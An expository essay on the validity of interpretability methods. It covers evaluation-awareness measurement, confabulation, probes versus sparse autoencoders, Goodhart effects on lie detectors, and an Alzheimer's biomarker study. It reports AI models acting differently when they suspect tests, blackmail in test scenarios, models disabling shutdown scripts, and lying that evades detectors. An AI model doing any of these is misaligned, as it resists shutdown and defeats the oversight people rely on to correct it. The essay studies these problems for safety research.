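A formula cannot supply that kind of knowledge. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that judge people. Several indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement supports a claim only if there is a good account of why they measure the intended property.

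### Does Claude suspect a test?

The study of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 relies on this kind of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether the model suspected a test, so they tried three ways of making suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions from their natural language autoencoder (NLA) changed as expected.

For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random points in its response. A grading model checked the descriptions for signs of suspicion, and one description with such a sign was enough for the transcript to count as "aware". The description "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, but one that mentioned only an Indian chemistry exam format did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

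| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on signs of suspicion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | More in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% of real coding sessions and under 1% of ordinary chats |
| Activations steered towards or away from awareness of a test | More or less, depending on direction | Moved in the expected direction on all six tests |
| Prompts rewritten to be more realistic | Less | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences could be chance |

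In seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. In one test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic reports signs of suspicion in 16% of cases.

In the steering experiment, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a similar prompt that did not. They added or subtracted this difference as the model worked. The signs of suspicion changed even on MMLU and GPQA, two standard knowledge tests where the model had written nothing about being tested.

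For the third experiment, Claude rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice question from GPQA about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted to identify it.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended these kinds of evidence, which come from groups that should differ and changes that should move the score. The results make it very unlikely that the NLA's mentions of testing are random. They do not show how often the model suspects a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing.

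The figures also depend on the number of descriptions. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and these errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by chance. The control groups allow for this, but the coding group has only 50 transcripts. Two of them counted as aware, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is clearly above that range, but a result just above 5% falls within it.

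### Suspicion, or text that looks like a test?

The NLA might be detecting text that looks like a test, whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. For example, the description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as a sign of suspicion, but a model could represent that format without concluding that anyone was evaluating it.

Most of the evidence fits both explanations. Test prompts look more like tests than real conversations do, and rewriting a prompt to be realistic removes the features that make it look like a test. Steering does not change the prompt, but it adds a direction derived from a statement about testing. If the NLA was run on the steered activations, the idea of testing in its output could have come from that direction, even if the model did not apply the idea to its own situation.

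Both coding sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure probably responded to the topic there. That is a small failure of discriminant validation. However, the researchers also included real conversations flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's rules, which can resemble safety tests. Signs of suspicion were rare in those too, so alarming content alone does not seem to produce them.

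A better test would follow Campbell and Fiske's approach. Researchers could collect four groups of transcripts: obvious tests, realistic tests that contain one subtle clue, real conversations about testing, and real conversations about something else. They could then compare the NLA's output with the model's answer when asked directly whether it thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs to direct questions because the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. These weaknesses differ from the NLA's, so agreement between the two methods would be more informative than agreement between two NLAs.

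### False claims in the descriptions

NLAs often make false claims about the text a model is reading, which researchers call confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from the NLAs' descriptions and check them against the text. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject, and claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details. In a description of a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a particular source that the text did not mention.

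Claims that recurred at several nearby points were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and give less weight to single details. "This is a test" is a theme, which is a reason to give it more weight. But a transcript counts as aware if just one of 50 descriptions contains a sign of suspicion, so the measure does not require the recurrence that the researchers recommend looking for. The accuracy figures come only from claims about the text, and claims about what the model thinks may be more or less reliable.

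More training does not clearly solve the problem, since the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs trained. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that standard training on three families of open models made the descriptions more useful for predicting the models' behaviour but also increased the unsupported details in them. Chen's alternative trains the NLA on the whole range of activations that a description could fit, instead of a single activation. It kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

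*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims with changes that included letting NLAs use activations from several layers and positions. It also found that long training could make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

The reconstruction score is a weak check on false claims because it measures agreement between two models that were trained together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the score shows whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is accurate. Similarly, a witness may pick the right man out of a line-up but misremember what he did.

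*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a good reconstruction score shows that a description's claims are true. Given a description, a model picked the matching activation from a set of 40 in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Making one claim in each description false lowered the rate only to 94.9%. The false claim changed the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one by only 0.06 degrees, whereas using a different activation's description changed it by almost 24 degrees. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that any one claim is true.

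Reconstruction can even come to depend on false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that pairs of models trained together in an artificial setting, where the researchers knew the truth, developed private codes. The descriptions used false wording that the second model had learned to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But a code that used "Korea" to mean "Japan" would survive translation, so their test could have missed it.

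### How independent are the checks?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between NLA descriptions and sparse autoencoder features. Both tools read the same model's activations, so both could detect information that the model has but does not use. The agreement is still evidence against pure invention, because a sparse autoencoder is much simpler than a language model and has less capacity to invent things. But the features usually stand for broad concepts, while the NLA makes more specific claims. A feature for "evaluation" would support the claim that the model represents the idea of testing, but not the claim that the model thinks it is being tested.

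Other parts of the study have more in common. The NLA's first module started as a copy of Opus 4.6. Its initial training used summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it read a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Claude also rewrote the prompts to make them realistic, and another Claude model judged whether the rewrites were more realistic. If Claude models share an idea of what a test looks like, that could make these steps agree. The researchers' hand-grading shows that the grading model read the descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions were correct about the model they described.

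The most independent evidence for NLAs comes from experiments that use them to change behaviour. In one, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the edit, as they had with the rabbit in the couplet. This produced odd answers more often than a random change of the same kind did. The edit did not simply promote the word the researchers wanted, and anyone could check whether the answer was odd. However, the effect was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear in the public version of the model.

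A similar experiment on suspicion would need a prediction about behaviour. One could run the same blackmail scenario many times and compare the runs in which the NLA detects suspicion with those in which it doesn't. Because the prompt is identical in every run, a difference between the two groups can't be due to how much the prompt looks like a test. If suspicion restrains the model, blackmail should be rarer in the runs where the NLA detects suspicion.

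## Is it enough that an interpretability method is useful?

Some researchers care more about whether a method lets people do something valuable than about whether it finds a model's true mechanism. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now judge methods by measurable success on chosen tasks.

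A project on this plan starts from a real goal, called a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Those models don't exist yet, so the researchers pick a *proxy task* they can measure today, such as suppressing this behaviour in a current model that shows it. A task is worth choosing if success would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more elaborate only if those fail.

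Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, without needing to know how it recognised a test, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

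The 8% still depends on a claim about the model's internals. If the direction also carried something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind's team doubt this happened but call it an important possibility to check.

### What changed the team's mind

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a limited number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would let anyone do.

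Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from the same team, therefore tried autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

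An ordinary linear probe, which can use all the activations at one layer, did better on new prompts than probes that used just a few autoencoder features. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe with few features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A probe limited to one feature could not fit the training examples, and one with about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

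The autoencoder was discarding some of the relevant information. Ordinary probes that the team trained on its rebuilt activations scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. A test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the loss.

The autoencoder did expose a flaw in the data. One of its best features for telling the two groups apart responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison. That probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the result may be a little unfair to autoencoders.

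Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to find similar flaws in data. Across many datasets, their probes built on autoencoder features also did worse on average than ordinary probes in each kind of condition they tested. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a stronger simple method for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the hope that autoencoders recover a model's real concepts. On artificial data whose true features were known, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

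Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing autoencoder research but still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. If researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends training a probe on examples of it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, and now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better.

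The work has also become more urgent, because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has more incidents to investigate, and doing so often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

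Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be a useful second line. Suppose reviewers who read transcripts catch 90 of 100 bad actions, and a monitor that reads activations catches 3 of the other 10. Those 3 catches are valuable even if the monitor would have done badly alone. But verification bias would make that 3 in 10 hard to measure in practice.

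### Will success carry over?

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task may not carry over to a new setting. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar prompts. In their view, researchers who know which assumption a method depends on can check that assumption before release and predict what will go wrong if it fails.

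For example, one kind of autoencoder learns concepts by comparing pairs of texts. It can separate mood from topic only if one sometimes changes without the other. If every cheerful text in the data is about holidays, the autoencoder may learn a single mixture of cheerfulness and holidays. A researcher who knows this can look for cheerful texts on other subjects. A high score on the original data would not reveal the problem.

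The harmful-request experiment offers some support to both sides. The ordinary probe worked on new jailbreaks although nobody had established what it was detecting, so a method can work on new cases without an explanation. But the researchers had predicted that the autoencoder-based probe would do better on new cases. When it didn't, they could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent isn't a combination of a few concepts. They learned which probe to use for this task, but much less about which to use for another.

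Nanda and colleagues published their case before Joshi and colleagues criticised it, but it contains a partial reply. They want researchers to test an explanation by using it to predict something. If refusal depends on a single direction, for instance, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. They also tell researchers to try their methods on different data and to look for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal. They don't reject understanding, and they would welcome complete reverse-engineering if it produced a method that did better on important tasks.

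They no longer think that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

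However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. Google DeepMind's team speculate that models specialised for coding may treat the script as a puzzle to solve. The original explanation can still be right about Gemini, but relying on it for every model would have been a mistake.

Testing under varied conditions answers the objection well when researchers can create those conditions. It works less well for future models, which Nanda and colleagues accept they can rarely study directly. Joshi and colleagues' approach has a related difficulty, because somebody must still check that its assumptions hold in the new model. The approach helps most when the assumption is easier to check than the behaviour itself, as with the cheerful texts.

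Judging research by its usefulness may also discourage important discoveries. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked in a comment how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be used for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they differ on how many. They suggest exploring for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests the findings. Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores more freely and uses such tasks mainly as a final check.

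### Training against a measure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, so a proxy task becomes less trustworthy as people work harder to do well on it. In an example from Google DeepMind's team, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions does very well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of their approach, treats this as a risk to the whole framework.

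Selection alone is enough to cause some of the problem. Let T be how honest a model is, and M its score on an honesty test, both measured from the average for all models. The score also contains an error E, so M = T + E. If T and E are independent and each follows a bell curve, then:

average honesty of models with score M = M × variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of E)

If differences in honesty and measurement error contribute equally to the variation in scores, a model that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points above it in honesty. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model is therefore selecting partly for errors that raise the score.

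Training can do more damage than selection, because it repeatedly changes the model in whatever direction improves the score. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and a detector catches 90. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for every lie the detector catches. The model learns to tell the truth in 60 of those 90 cases, and in the other 30 it learns to lie in a way the detector misses.

| | Before training | After training |
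|---|---|---|
| Lies the detector catches | 90 | 0 |
| Lies the detector misses | 10 | 40 |
| Detector's sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

The training cut the model's lies from 100 to 40, but the detector now flags none. Its 90% sensitivity no longer applies, because the remaining lies are the kinds it cannot catch. This can happen without the model intending to evade the detector, because training rewards a low reading however the model achieves it.

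Detectors that read activations can fail in the same way. A probe detects a particular pattern, and training can change the activations so that the model represents a lie differently. So a high AUC before training does not show that the probe will work afterwards. Drug trials have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, since a drug chosen for its effect on amyloid may not help patients.

A detector that survived this pressure would be very useful. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that developers could use it to make models honest as well as to catch dishonest ones. According to Web Directions' *Don't Fight Backprop*, the interpretability company Goodfire has used a frozen probe, which does not change during training, to reduce hallucinations (made-up facts) without teaching the model to hide them. This case is favourable because people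 can check the model's statements against the facts. For a hidden belief or intention, there may be no comparable way to tell whether training removed it or only stopped the probe from detecting it.

One precaution is to avoid optimising for the result being measured. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, the researchers could reasonably adjust their steering until it suppressed test awareness, but not until it produced more blackmail, because they wanted to measure the rate of misbehaviour. Some directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail. If the researchers had kept only the directions that did, their selection would have determined the result.

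### A possible Alzheimer's biomarker

Interpretability can also help us learn about the world a model was trained on. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes a project with Prima Mente, which had built a model of human DNA called Pleiades. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades reads the sequence of these fragments and their methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active.

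Prima Mente used Pleiades to build an Alzheimer's classifier with data from 81 people, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis. Goodfire then investigated what the classifier relied on. Probes could predict a fragment's length and methylation from Pleiades' activations. Using a sparse autoencoder and a method for estimating each feature's contribution, Goodfire found nine features responsible for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, which surprised the researchers because they had expected methylation to matter most.

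The researchers tested the idea with a much simpler classifier. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data. They built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cells the fragments came from, then tested all the classifiers on 25 people from a separate study.

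| Information used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could change in a larger group. The combined classifier had an AUC of only 0.51 on data from a Parkinson's study, which suggests that it does not simply detect any disease that destroys nerve cells. That comparison does not show whether it could separate Alzheimer's from other dementias.

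Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. The research page more cautiously calls it an early proof of concept, and warns that fragment length might reflect something other than the disease, such as how researchers collected the data.

By the pragmatists' standard, it matters whether a simpler approach would have led to the same idea. Cancer researchers were already studying fragment length, so a team could have tried all three kinds of information without looking inside Pleiades. But Goodfire reports that nobody had systematically explored fragment length for Alzheimer's, and its own researchers had expected a different answer. Looking inside the model at least changed what they tested first.

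The project makes two claims that need different evidence. One is that people with Alzheimer's have a different pattern of DNA fragment lengths in their blood. Researchers can test this in new patients without knowing anything about Pleiades, preferably using amyloid scans or autopsies as the reference standard, since clinical diagnoses are often wrong. The claim could be true even if Goodfire misread the model.

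The other claim is that the original classifier relies on fragment length. This could be true even if the biomarker were worthless, for example if a laboratory had handled the patients' blood differently in a way that changed the lengths. A successful trial in new patients wouldn't confirm the claim either, because length could predict the disease while the classifier used something else that varies with length. A more direct test would be to shorten or lengthen the fragments given to the classifier, keep their methylation as similar as possible, and see whether its predictions change.
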